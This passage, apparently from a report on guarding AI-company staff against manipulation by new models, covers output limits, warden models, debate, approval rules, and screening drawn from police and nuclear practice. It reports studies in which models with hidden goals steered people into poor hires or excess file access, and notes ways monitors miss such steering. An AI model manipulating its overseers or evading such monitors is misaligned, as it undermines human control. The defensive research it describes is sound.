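There is little evidence that a voice or a face persuades people more than text does. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. They cite studies of human persuaders in which political messages were slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Face-to-face contact might matter more in a long relationship, which these studies did not cover.

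Text is a practical place to start because a company can count the words, search them and hold them back until someone is ready to read them. Speech is harder to limit. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a model could speak 230 words in 92 seconds, more than four times the length of a limited text reply. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, and although most of them make no difference to the viewer, it is hard to tell which ones do. If staff need a chart, the model can supply the numbers and ordinary software can draw it.

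### Lost usefulness, and studying a model that says little

The limits in the debating experiment would make the model nearly useless to most engineers. An engineer who asked for 100 replies a day would spend more than two and a half hours waiting, and few of the answers would fit into 51 words. *Contest* acknowledges a similar drawback of low-bandwidth oracles, which people can't freely question or ask to clarify their terms. A company under competitive pressure is unlikely to accept these limits for everyday work, but it might accept them for a new model's first week, when only a few evaluators are using it.

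The limits also hide some of what evaluators are looking for. Suppose a model gives a revealing answer to 1% of questions. With twenty yes-or-no answers, an evaluator has only an 18% chance of seeing one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 answers, or 300 bits, which is more than a 51-word reply carries. A program could ask the questions and report only the number of revealing answers, which would take about 8 bits. But someone would have to decide in advance what counts as revealing, and the evaluator would miss unexpected remarks that would have prompted new questions.

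Answers to narrow questions also depend heavily on the wording. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a tool that answers questions about another model's internal activity could tell what that model was going to recommend, which the researchers already knew. When they asked, "What answer is this model going to give?", the tool was right in 2 of 16 cases. When they asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive", it was right in 11 of 16, from the same internal activity. They concluded that a negative result means little unless someone has tried the same wording on cases with a known answer. An evaluator allowed only a few short answers may have none to spare for such tests.

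A model may also behave differently in short answers than in the long conversations most people will have with it. Evaluators who have seen only scores and single words can't tell how it will treat a lonely user after three hours, so somebody in the company has to read its full-length replies before the public does. The company could start with fixed lists and automatic scoring, move to short text for a few evaluators, and allow longer replies as the results come in. The evaluators who read the longest replies should have the fewest other powers, such as access to the weights or a vote on release.

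## Mediated channels between the model and those who decide

Someone has to read a new model's full-length replies, but that person doesn't have to be the one who acts on them. Mediated channels come in four kinds.

Suppose a model asks an engineer for access to one more folder. An adviser could read the conversation and privately warn the engineer, who could ignore the warning. An editor could rewrite the request before the engineer sees it. A second approver could have to agree before the model gets access. Under a full separation, the engineer who talks to the model can't grant access and has to pass the request to someone who never talks to the model.

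Researchers have tested advisers directly and second opinions indirectly. The case for separation comes from police and intelligence work, and the case for an editor rests mostly on reasoning.

### A warden that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave the adviser's job to a second AI model, the warden. They recruited 120 people online, each of whom made four decisions with help from an AI model, in conversations of 9 to 11 turns. Participants chose between two job candidates, picked one of three investment funds, settled on a strategy to pitch to a board, and decided which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or to let the coding assistant open their whole home directory for a simple website project. In the other two, it honestly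 tried to help.

Some participants also had a warden, a second model that read the conversation after each of the persuader's messages and either sent the participant a private note or stayed silent. It could not see the persuader's private reasoning or block anything. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and stronger model.

The model with a hidden goal got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Not all of the 30.4% is due to manipulation, since some people would have made the worse choice anyway. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch, but only 19 for hiring.

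In the honest conversations, though, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 points. In the investment task, the honest adviser favoured the fund with the best expected return. The warden flagged this as possible manipulation, which reinforced some participants' wish to avoid the worst outcome. In the hiring task, it too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In one note, it criticised the adviser for doing what a good colleague would do, raising doubts about a candidate just after the participant had expressed a preference for that person.

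The other two tasks were less worrying. Participants with a warden gave an honest coding assistant less access, but they usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the file it needed. A security team might consider that an improvement. In the board pitch task, participants with a warden were more likely to choose the better strategy even when the model was honest.

Hiring was also the only task in which the warden's benefit was not statistically significant. Wachowiak and colleagues report that the warden was less effective at warning people in this task. The study was also small. If the groups were equal, it had about 30 manipulative hiring conversations with a warden and 30 without. A study would need roughly 80 of each to detect a 19-point fall reliably.

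An AI company should take particular note of the hiring result, because many of its decisions resemble hiring decisions. A warden can point out that a website project doesn't need someone's entire home directory, but there is no comparable test for which candidate is better, or for whether an odd result should delay a model's release.

Whether a warden is worth its false alarms depends on how often models manipulate people. If a share m of conversations is manipulative, the warden prevents about 0.35m bad decisions per conversation and causes about 0.086(1 − m). When both mistakes do equal harm, the two balance at

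m = 0.086 / (0.35 + 0.086) ≈ 0.20

so the warden pays for itself only if at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If the true figure is one in a hundred, each bad decision prevented has to be worth about 24 good ones lost. That could easily be true of decisions about who can copy a model's weights, but it won't be true of most questions that engineers ask in a day.

### Weaker wardens in simulated conversations

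To compare designs cheaply, Wachowiak and colleagues used AI models in place of human participants and ran 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios. In one scenario, a model in a sealed test environment asks its safety operator for internet access. In another, a lead researcher presses a reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved safety findings. Computing cost $1,050, or less than 7 cents a conversation, so the expense of running a warden is unlikely to deter a company.

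| Warden | Manipulative model's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| No more capable than the model it protects | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the manipulator | 10.8% |

The strongest wardens did significantly better than the weakest, but most of the benefit came from having any warden at all. A company that doesn't yet trust its newest model could therefore use an older one to watch it. The false alarms lowered honest models' success by 14.8 points, a larger drop than in the human study.

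Manipulative models succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. The warden issued more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative models as about honest ones, but medium-risk warnings were more common with honest models. A company could show staff only the high-risk warnings and log the others, though it would need to check that the same pattern holds with people.

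These figures exaggerate how much a warden would help people, because the simulated participants followed its advice far more closely than the human ones did. The human study also leaves open whether people reacted to the advice itself or just became warier because a warden was there.

Both experiments probably made the warden's job easier than it would be inside an AI company. The persuading models manipulated people because the researchers had told them to, and their instructions gave them no reason to influence the warden as well. If a company used an older model as the warden for a newer one, and both had picked up the same flaw in training, the older model might fail to flag the problem.

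The researchers also told the warden to look for tactics such as false urgency, guilt and false claims of authority. This approach, like searching transcripts for such tactics, could miss a model that persuades people with a calm and selective account of the facts.

A warden is also a source of AI advice, and participants rated their trust in it 3.9 out of 5 on average. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it could treat some people's values as more suspect than others'. A company should therefore test its warden on honest conversations before relying on it, and record how often a warning leads staff to change a good decision.

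### Rewriting the model's answers

A weaker but more trusted model could act as an editor, restating every answer in plain prose without the compliments or the urgency. This goes further than a warden, because the reader never sees the original model's words. Wachowiak and colleagues mention rewriting only as an alternative to their approach and did not test it. Indirect evidence suggests that an editor would change an answer's tone more than its content, and that much of the persuasive effect comes from the content.

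A faithful rewrite keeps the model's factual claims, and the number of such claims predicted persuasion well in the contest with elite debaters. If the model picked only facts that favour one option, the editor passes on that selection, and the flat style may make it look more neutral than it is.

Tone probably matters more for attachment, as the British trial of warm and cold models suggests. An editor that removed a model's jokes and claims to have feelings might therefore help staff who use the model every day.

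An editor could also be told to cut claims, such as those it can't confirm. This would protect better against persuasion, but the editor would then determine which claims the reader sees. A weaker model might delete a qualification that makes a technical answer correct, and rewriting code risks breaking it.

An editor working in both directions might also help by hiding from the model who is asking. The warden study gives little reason to expect much benefit from this. For half of the manipulative conversations, the researchers gave the persuader the participant's personality scores and answers to a short knowledge questionnaire. This made no significant difference. However, the estimates ranged from 19 points worse in hiring to 20 points better in the board pitch, so the study was too small to rule out a real effect.

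A company could test an editor on its own staff. It would plant a few odd remarks and errors in both a model's original answers and the rewritten ones, then give each version to a different group. It could then compare how far each group's opinions moved and how many of the planted remarks each group noticed.

### Second opinions

A company can also ask a second model to argue against the first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people find the right answer. Participants first chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. Some then questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the statement the researchers had assigned it, whether true or false. Others read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up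 to 100 words each.

The debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They had started below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. The single adviser made people more confident but left their accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). An engineer who consults only one model is in much the same position as the people who had a single adviser.

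Even after a debate, 57.6% is a poor score for important decisions. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of answers were right when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of answers met that threshold. A company could act on confident verdicts in low-stakes matters and send the rest for an independent check.

Combining several people's answers also helped. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. The researchers calculated this from answers participants had already given, so nobody has yet tested weighted voting as a working procedure. In a separate experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

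AI models that judged the same debates had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the large models could already answer many of the questions, so debate had less room to improve their results.

Gemma 3 4B collapsed as a judge even though it was among the two best wardens in the simulations of Wachowiak and colleagues, measured by how well it balanced stopping manipulators against letting honest models through. A warden has to notice that something looks wrong and tell somebody, which is a different job from deciding which of two fluent arguments is true. A small model may therefore be good enough to raise alarms but not to give approvals.

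Asking several copies of one model gives less protection than it seems to. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels that didn't have to agree, copies in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than copies in a mistaken minority. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. These experiments gave the judges artificial beliefs and used simple questions with two possible answers, so they are more useful for deciding what a company should test than for predicting its results.

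### Two evaluators or three

The same problem arises when a company asks a second evaluator to sign off on a risky step. Let q be the chance that a manipulative model persuades any one person to approve it, and assume that people decide independently. If two people must both agree, the chance that the step goes ahead is q². If a majority of three is enough, the chance is

3q² − 2q³

The success rates from the warden study give a rough idea of how the rules compare.

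| Approval rule | No warden (q = 65.4%) | With a warden (q = 30.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 65% | 30% |
| Two people, both must agree | 43% | 9% |
| Majority of three | 72% | 22% |

Majority voting makes things worse when a model can persuade most people, because the few who resist are outvoted. For a step that could do serious damage, each approver should have a veto. But vetoes also block sound requests. If two approvers each wrongly reject 10% of sound requests, and do so independently, together they will block 19%.

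Two people who read the same transcript won't decide independently. A second approver would be a better check if they never saw the model's argument. They could instead look at the task and the folder's contents for a request to open a folder, or at the test results for a release decision.

Evaluators who work side by side should each write down their verdict and their confidence in it before they talk. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record of their initial views in case one of them later gives in. When they disagree, the company can look into why instead of asking them to settle it between themselves.

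### Why hostage negotiators do not command

Intelligence services and police forces often have someone other than the person in contact with a source make the decisions. In one version, which British police call the "sterile corridor", officers who handle informants pass what they learn to an intermediary, who removes details that could reveal the source before passing it to investigators. This protects the informant and discourages detectives from using their own informants to suit a case. Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, one officer on the handling team deals with the informant day to day and another, usually called the controller, oversees how the police use the informant.

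The controller is supposed to notice when the handler's judgement slips, but this fails if the controller depends on the handler's own account, as FBI managers did in the Leung case.

Hostage negotiators are a closer match for model evaluators, because building rapport is part of their job. Todd Nelson, a police sergeant in Jonesboro, Arkansas, learned the danger of working alone in June 2007, when James Rouse held his estranged wife, Donna, at gunpoint. Nelson, who had attended one three-day seminar on negotiation, talked with Rouse for twelve hours while trying to keep the notes and plan ahead. In the morning, after police had cut off the utilities and used tear gas, Rouse killed Donna and himself.

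Nelson (2009), in *A Team Approach to Crisis Negotiation*, argues for dividing the work among five people. One talks, one coaches by passing notes, one keeps a log, and one gathers information. The fifth leads the team and is its only link to the commander at the scene. Nelson quotes a rule taught by Dominick Misino, a retired New York negotiator: "Commanders do not negotiate and negotiators do not command." He explains that the person talking is "in the fight" and can lose sight of the wider situation.

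The rule is old and still in use. The FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1981) told police never to negotiate alone, and listed willingness "to accept responsibility with no authority" among the qualities of a good negotiator. *Crisis Negotiations Teams*, a section of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department manual, lets negotiators choose their technique but leaves decisions about hostages, suspects and tactics to the incident commander. Under a policy reviewed in January 2026, Kent Police keep at least two negotiators and a coordinator available around the clock.

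Mediated channels appeal to an AI company mainly because persuading somebody without authority achieves little by itself. The FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin advised negotiators to answer a demand by promising to try to convince their boss. An evaluator who can't grant access can honestly say the same to a model that asks for it. Nelson calls bureaucracy a friend because the delay it causes also gives other people time to look at the request.

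The company could divide the work as the Los Angeles manual does. Evaluators would choose the questions and follow up on strange answers. Other people, who don't talk to the model, would decide what permissions it gets and whether to release it.

Some teams also have a member who watches the negotiator. The FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin recommended that a psychologist stay out of the talks to remain objective, and assess the state of mind of both the negotiator and the hostage-taker. It warned that emotionally involved negotiators often fail to notice their own voices becoming tense. An evaluator who is growing fond of a model may also fail to notice the change, so a colleague could read some of their conversations solely to check for it.

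Advice during a conversation can do harm as well as good. *The backstage work negotiators do when communicating with persons in crisis* (Stokoe and Sikveland, 2019) examines 31 hours of recordings in which one British police negotiator talked to a person threatening suicide while a second made suggestions in the background. Some suggestions led to progress and others disrupted the conversation. *Understanding the Communication Dynamics Inherent to Police Hostage and Crisis Negotiation* (Grubb, 2021) reports that the riskier suggestions were lines for the first negotiator to pass on to the person in crisis.

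As a beginner, Nelson wrote ideas on a flip chart to pass the time and was astonished when a far more experienced negotiator used them. He later concluded that negotiators are desperate for anything to fill a silence. Staff who are tired or unsure may rely on a warden's notes in the same way, so it may be safer for the warden to tell them what to check than to write their reply.

Separating the people who talk to a model from those who decide can fail if the two groups stop communicating. In 1993, the FBI surrounded the compound of a religious group near Waco, Texas. The Department of Justice describes the FBI's crisis team as working under one on-site commander. UVA Magazine's *The Voice of Reason* reports that Gary Noesner led 24 negotiators who secured the release of 35 people. Noesner says poor communication between the negotiators and the tactical commanders undermined the FBI's strategy.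 The siege ended in a fire that killed more than 70 people.

The FBI later developed training for the people in charge. *Negotiation Concepts for Commanders* explains that police leaders who don't understand negotiators' methods may make decisions that hinder the negotiators. Executives who decide whether to release a model should likewise learn how its evaluators work and what their tests can miss. They can do this without talking to the model.

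Negotiators also need protection from their own superiors. *Negotiating with the Unknown* (Volpe, Cambria and colleagues, 2007) describes how a coordinator in New York keeps police chiefs away from the officer who is negotiating. A chief may be in a hurry because traffic is blocked or because he has theatre tickets. The equivalent in an AI company is an executive with a launch date, and evaluators would benefit from having someone else deal with that executive.

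This evidence comes from experience, not from comparisons of incidents with and without the rule. Hostage negotiators also know from the start that they face an opponent and usually go home within a day, whereas evaluators may spend months with a model that is nearly always helpful. This is a reason to expect evaluators to lose perspective more slowly and be less likely to notice it.

### What reaches the decision-maker

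Decision-makers who don't read the model's output themselves depend on someone else's account of it. If the model has won over an evaluator, that evaluator's report will pass the model's influence on to decision-makers who trust the evaluator as a colleague. To reduce this risk, two evaluators could write their reports independently, and the decision-makers could also see test scores that neither evaluator had interpreted.

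Summaries also leave things out. During the Jonesboro siege, Nelson handed the log to a crime-scene technician, who stopped taking notes because the police were taping every call. Two hours later, Nelson needed to know when he had last spoken to the hostage, and nobody had written it down. The tapes may have been good evidence, but he couldn't get the answer from them quickly enough.

Evaluators who have only a summary of a model's answer, and no convenient way to check the original, can miss important details. An odd choice of word may be revealing, as may the absence of a doubt the model used to express, and a short summary will probably leave out both. Reports should therefore quote the exact words of any passage that worried the evaluator. A decision-maker who wants to know more should ask the evaluator instead of chatting with the model.

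Intelligence services accept some of this loss to avoid exposing their sources. Under a directive from the US Director of Central Intelligence, recipients should learn about sources and methods only as far as their work requires, and staff should remove such details where they can. An AI company doesn't need to protect its model in this way, so it can keep the full transcript and restrict who reads it.

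Hiding where information came from can also make one source look like several. If an investigator receives two reports and doesn't know that both came from one informant, the second looks like confirmation of the first. An executive could make the same mistake with a safety report, a code review and a research summary that three different people prepared with the same model. Each document should therefore list the model used to prepare it and the claims that somebody checked by other means.

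## Psychological screening of exposed staff

A company that keeps most of its employees away from a new model still has to choose the few who will talk to it, and it would prefer people who are hard to manipulate. The forum proposal for a small dedicated staff of "model whisperers" includes a screening list for this purpose.

A useful screen would have to predict whether a trained employee will make a bad decision after months of work with a model that doesn't exist yet. There is no public record of such decisions, so nobody can check a test against them. Researchers have instead measured who gives in during conversations lasting a few minutes, usually about matters with no consequences for the participants.

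A company would also have to screen for several separate weaknesses. An employee with gambling debts may be easy to bribe, and a lonely one may grow attached to a friendly model, yet both could be excellent at spotting a bad argument. Some people who developed delusions during heavy chatbot use had no psychiatric history, so a medical questionnaire would have missed them.

### Who gives way to an AI

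In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In three of the four experiments, participants finished with a questionnaire on ten traits that are supposed to make people easy to persuade.

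The scores were weak predictors of who would be persuaded. A person scoring one standard deviation above average, higher than about five-sixths of the group, was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded than someone with an average score. Most of this difference came from "need for cognition", a disposition to think hard about things. People with more of it were harder to persuade.

If the same relationship held for a company's applicants, and their scores followed a bell curve, hiring only from the less persuadable half would lower the average chance of persuasion by about 3 points, and hiring only from the best-scoring tenth would lower it by about 7. These estimates are optimistic because participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, which may have affected their answers, and, unlike applicants, they had no job to gain by describing themselves as careful thinkers.

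Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves knowledgeable in a subject got more answers right at the start, but the models persuaded them about as easily as anyone else. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this result covers few real experts. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, reports by contrast that people who rated their own expertise lower were easier to influence. The two studies used different tasks, and both relied on self-rated expertise. A company would do better to test what candidates know than to ask them to rate themselves.

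Circumstances mattered far more than traits. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some participants talked with a model that had argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 48% of those who had not been told the right answers, but only 21% of those who had seen the right answer after each conversation. This 27-point gap is about four times what a company might gain by hiring from the best-scoring tenth.

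People who were more confident in their particular answer were also harder to persuade. Among people who began with the right answer, Jones and colleagues estimate that a model would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. A company can't do much about its employees' personalities, but it can plant questions with known answers in their work and tell them promptly when the model gets one wrong. This won't help with questions that nobody can settle for months, such as whether a research plan is good.

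The company might instead test whether candidates can spot manipulation, but people can spot it and still go along with it. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in AI conversations, people who did better on a test of susceptibility to misinformation flagged slightly more of the tactics (a correlation of 0.19) but were about as likely as everyone else to do what the AI wanted.

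*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that neither participants' knowledge of AI nor their trust in it predicted who was persuaded. However, an exercise of about 15 minutes, in which people played the part of a language model in training, made them harder to persuade. Giving everyone a short training session may therefore achieve more than trying to identify the people who need it.

### Personality and tailored messages

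The evidence is contradictory on whether personality tests, which employers often use to screen staff, can identify people who are vulnerable to manipulation. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, covers research on social engineering, in which an attacker tricks staff into giving away access or information. Agreeable people are generally more vulnerable because they are trusting, and extraverts tend to be as well. Studies disagree on whether people high in neuroticism or openness are more or less affected by attempts to influence them. Senior employees were less swayed by a message that invoked authority, but no less swayed by one that claimed to be urgent.

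Another way to test whether personality matters is to give the persuading model a profile of the person. If certain arguments work on certain kinds of people, the model should then do better. Wachowiak and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models were more persuasive when they could tailor their messages to personal details, and a third in which demographic and political details made no difference. In their own warden experiment, personality scores gave the manipulative model no significant advantage.

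*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person dependent on it. When the aim was harmful, the model moved people's beliefs by 10.4 points on a 100-point scale if it had their profile and by 9.7 if it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

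Four AI models then estimated how far each person's beliefs had moved, using the transcript and the person's starting belief. Their estimates correlated with the real change at between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding demographic details and personality scores helped one model a little and made almost no difference to the other three. The scores may contain information that those models failed to use. Still, a company that already logs its staff's conversations would probably learn more by reading a sample of them than by buying a personality test.

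These results don't prove that everyone is equally easy to influence. Some people might be easier to persuade with almost any argument, even if a profile of them doesn't help a persuader choose which one to use.

People's backgrounds also made little difference to whether AI or humans persuaded them more. Hackenburg and colleagues split participants into 49 groups using 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the groups. Its lead was 5.4 points among people who knew the issue well and 7.0 among those who knew less. The lead was much smaller among people who already leaned towards the policy (3.7 points) than among those who leaned against it (8.7), perhaps because the first group had less room to increase their support.

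However, each of these figures is the difference between an AI's effect and a human's, so it doesn't measure resistance to AI. If an AI moves one person by 15 points and a human moves the same person by 9, the difference is 6 points. The difference is also 6 for someone whom the AI moves by 7 and the human by 1, although that person is far harder to persuade. All participants had also chosen to take part, and people who would refuse such a conversation may respond differently.

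### Looking for a few people among many

Suppose researchers develop a fairly good test. Of 100 candidates, 5 are highly susceptible, and the test is right 80% of the time for susceptible and resistant people alike. It flags 4 of the 5 susceptible candidates and 19 of the other 95. The company turns away 23 people, most of them wrongly, and clears 77, one of whom is highly susceptible.

That may be acceptable for a small team. If the company picked ten evaluators at random from all 100 candidates, there would be a 42% chance that at least one was highly susceptible. Picking only from the 77 who passed would lower that chance to 13%. But if the company screened 3,000 engineers and the rates stayed the same, the test would flag 690 people, 570 of them wrongly, and still pass 30 who were highly susceptible.

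None of the AI research points to a test nearly this good. If test scores and susceptibility both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.2, the test would catch only about two of the five when it selected 23 people. That correlation is about as strong as the link between the misinformation test and flagging. Choosing 23 people at random would catch about one.

Tests do worse still when the people they are meant to find are rarer. The US Department of Energy has used the polygraph, or lie detector, to screen laboratory staff for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the National Research Council worked out what to expect from testing a hypothetical 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a more accurate test than the research justified assuming.

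| Test | People tested | People it should find | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility, 80% accurate | 100 | 5 | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| Susceptibility, correlation of 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 23 | about 2 | about 3 |
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 10 | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| Polygraph, set to avoid false alarms | 10,000 | 10 | 41 | 2 | 8 |

On the cautious setting, the polygraph would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly but miss eight of the ten spies. A company offered a "99% accurate" test should therefore ask how many of the people it is trying to identify would pass.

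The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff. If agencies used it at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate an employee further, not to act against them. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with. The committee knew of no such test for spies, and an AI company has none for susceptibility to manipulation.

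The committee thought the polygraph might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because employees believe it works. A test for susceptibility wouldn't have this benefit, because being easy to persuade isn't a choice that a test could deter. The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

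### Nuclear weapons staff and undercover officers

The US armed forces have long used the Personnel Reliability Program to screen the people who handle nuclear weapons. Officials interview each candidate and review their background investigation, medical history and personnel file. ClearanceJobs (2025) reports that everyone selected is subject to drug tests, and that some staff in nuclear command and control face random polygraphs.

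The programme looks mostly at conduct. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) lists the grounds for removal: alcohol abuse, drug abuse, negligence, serious offences or contempt for authority, poor attitude, and aberrant behaviour or traits that would make the person unreliable. When Abrams wrote, the armed forces had not adopted recommendations to add standard psychological tests and an interview to assess emotional stability.

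The checks continue after selection. The Department of Defense's current manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), requires officials to observe certified staff frequently. Staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and must agree to let officials look at medical, police and credit records. An official can suspend someone briefly without starting to remove them, and can request reinstatement once the problem has gone. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* similarly evaluates people with access to nuclear materials and explosive devices on a continuous basis.

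The armed forces removed 4.3% of the people in their programme in 1975 (5,128 of 119,625) and 2.9% in 1990 (1,900 of 66,510). Over the whole period, drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals and aberrant behaviour or traits for 20%. All these people had passed the initial screening. At 3% a year, about one in seven of those who pass would lose their certification within five years, which is a strong reason to repeat the checks.

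These figures show that officials acted on what they found, but not how much harm the programme prevented, because nobody ran comparable nuclear units without it. Abrams thought the fall in removals came mainly from the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy introduced in 1981. AI companies have no test that detects a model's influence on staff the way a urine test detects drugs.

Abrams also describes the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held certification. Between July 1989 and January 1990, three certified men killed seven people. Recent reviews had found no reason to remove any of them from the programme. One of the three, Shyam Drizpaul, was known to drink heavily and carry an unregistered handgun, and had claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Another certified man, an 18-year-old Marine, killed himself in January 1989 after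 talking about suicide for weeks. If anyone had reported this, the programme would have taken him off nuclear duties.

We can't estimate how often the programme fails from a few cases at one base, and violence is very different from being misled by a model. But in two of these cases, the warning signs appeared in everyday behaviour after the men had passed selection.

Undercover policing resembles an evaluator's job more closely, because an officer may spend months building rapport with people with hostile aims. Police forces generally want undercover officers who are emotionally stable, cope well with stress and have a settled life outside the job. The FBI assesses its undercover staff before, during and after an assignment. Police forces publish little about how many officers they reject or withdraw, so the case for these assessments depends mainly on professional judgement.

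The post-assignment assessment is the part most worth copying. In the British trial of daily conversations, people's distress at parting from the model rose most in the final week. An evaluator finishing a long posting may therefore need a check-in just when a manager would assume the risk was over.

### Law, concealment and false confidence

The law limits how closely an AI company can copy the armed forces' screening. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about mental health before they make a job offer. Employers can require existing staff to have a medical examination only if it is job-related and necessary for the business, and some psychological tests count as medical examinations. Another federal law stops most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs. In Britain and the European Union, data-protection law gives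 health information extra protection.

Excluding everyone who has ever had depression would also be unfair and legally risky, because nothing in the persuasion research shows that such people make worse evaluators. A work sample would avoid much of this difficulty, since the company wouldn't need to know anything about candidates' health. It could ask every candidate to review a model's work containing planted errors, each with a persuasive explanation, and count how many they catch. The task resembles the job, though nobody has shown that the results predict how people do after months with a model.

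Staff who fear losing their work will hide their problems. By 2014, some nuclear bases were suspending people over a sprained ankle or an eye appointment, though the rules did not require it. Some conscientious staff therefore went without medical care, while others reported stress to get out of difficult duties. The Department of Defense (2012) had already stated that losing certification was not a punishment or a basis for discipline, but that does little to reassure someone who wants to keep the job. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, a later version of the manual, is meant to simplify these decisions.

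Under the current rules, a member of the programme who has been sexually assaulted can report it confidentially. If a medical official decides that the person needs a break from nuclear duties, the official recommends a suspension without revealing the assault. An AI company could adapt this arrangement by having an outside clinician tell a manager only that someone should not work with the model for two weeks.

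Screening can also make a company too confident in the people who pass. The National Research Council warned that faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. In the earlier example, a candidate who passes the test has a 1.3% chance of being highly susceptible, down from 5% before the test. If the company then let those who passed approve risky steps alone, that could easily add more risk than the test had removed.

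### Regular check-ins

A test given before someone interacts with a model can't detect how the model later affects them or account for changes in the model. Regular check-ins can do both, and they don't require anyone to predict who will be vulnerable.

In a short monthly check-in, someone with no say over promotions could ask each evaluator the same few questions: whether they feel sad when sessions end, whether the model seems to be pushing them towards anything, and whether they have changed their mind about what the model should be allowed to do. Researchers have used questions like the first two in trials with AI, but nobody has tested whether asking them protects staff.

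Suppose a monthly check-in detects only 30% of the people whose judgement has slipped. If each month's chance of detection were independent, the company would identify 88% of them within six months. The real figure would be lower, because someone who hides a change in March will probably hide it in April, and six months is long enough to do a lot of damage. But false alarms are much less serious than at selection. If the check-ins wrongly raised concerns about 5 people in 100 each month, the company would have five unnecessary conversations, whereas 19 people would have lost their posting under the earlier test.

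If check-ins are voluntary, the people who most need them may stay away. Making them compulsory would raise attendance but probably wouldn't make anyone more honest. The company can partly compensate by tracking evidence that doesn't depend on self-reports, such as how many planted errors each evaluator catches each month.

Check-ins can also catch temporary problems, which selection at the start would miss. The nuclear manual treats short-term stress as a possible reason to take someone off duty temporarily, and lack of sleep was a factor in one of the delusion cases. An evaluator who has just been bereaved, or has a newborn and hardly sleeps, may be unsuited to the work for a few months. The company could let evaluators swap sessions with a colleague without giving a reason.

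## What research on leaving cults shows about recovery

If a check-in finds that an evaluator's judgement has worsened, the company needs to know how people recover from prolonged influence. Most experiments with AI end within minutes or weeks, so they offer little help. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied people who left cults, or high-control groups, which closely regulate their members' time, relationships and beliefs. The researchers have disagreed for much of that time about what cults do to their members.

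### The brainwashing dispute

In 1961 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described how "thought reform" worked in Communist China. The authorities controlled what people could hear, pressed them to confess, demanded moral purity and taught them stock phrases that cut off argument. The psychologist Margaret Singer, who worked with former members of American cults, saw related pressures in those groups. She wrote in 1979 that their practices narrowed members' attention, limited their relationships and devalued reasoning, whether or not anyone intended them to.

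Neither account portrays members as robots, but a cruder version spread after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana. Eileen Barker (1986), a sociologist at the London School of Economics, recounts in *Religious Movements* that many people decided only mind control could explain the deaths. Psychologists and psychiatrists supplied most of the arguments for brainwashing, and most sociologists rejected those arguments.

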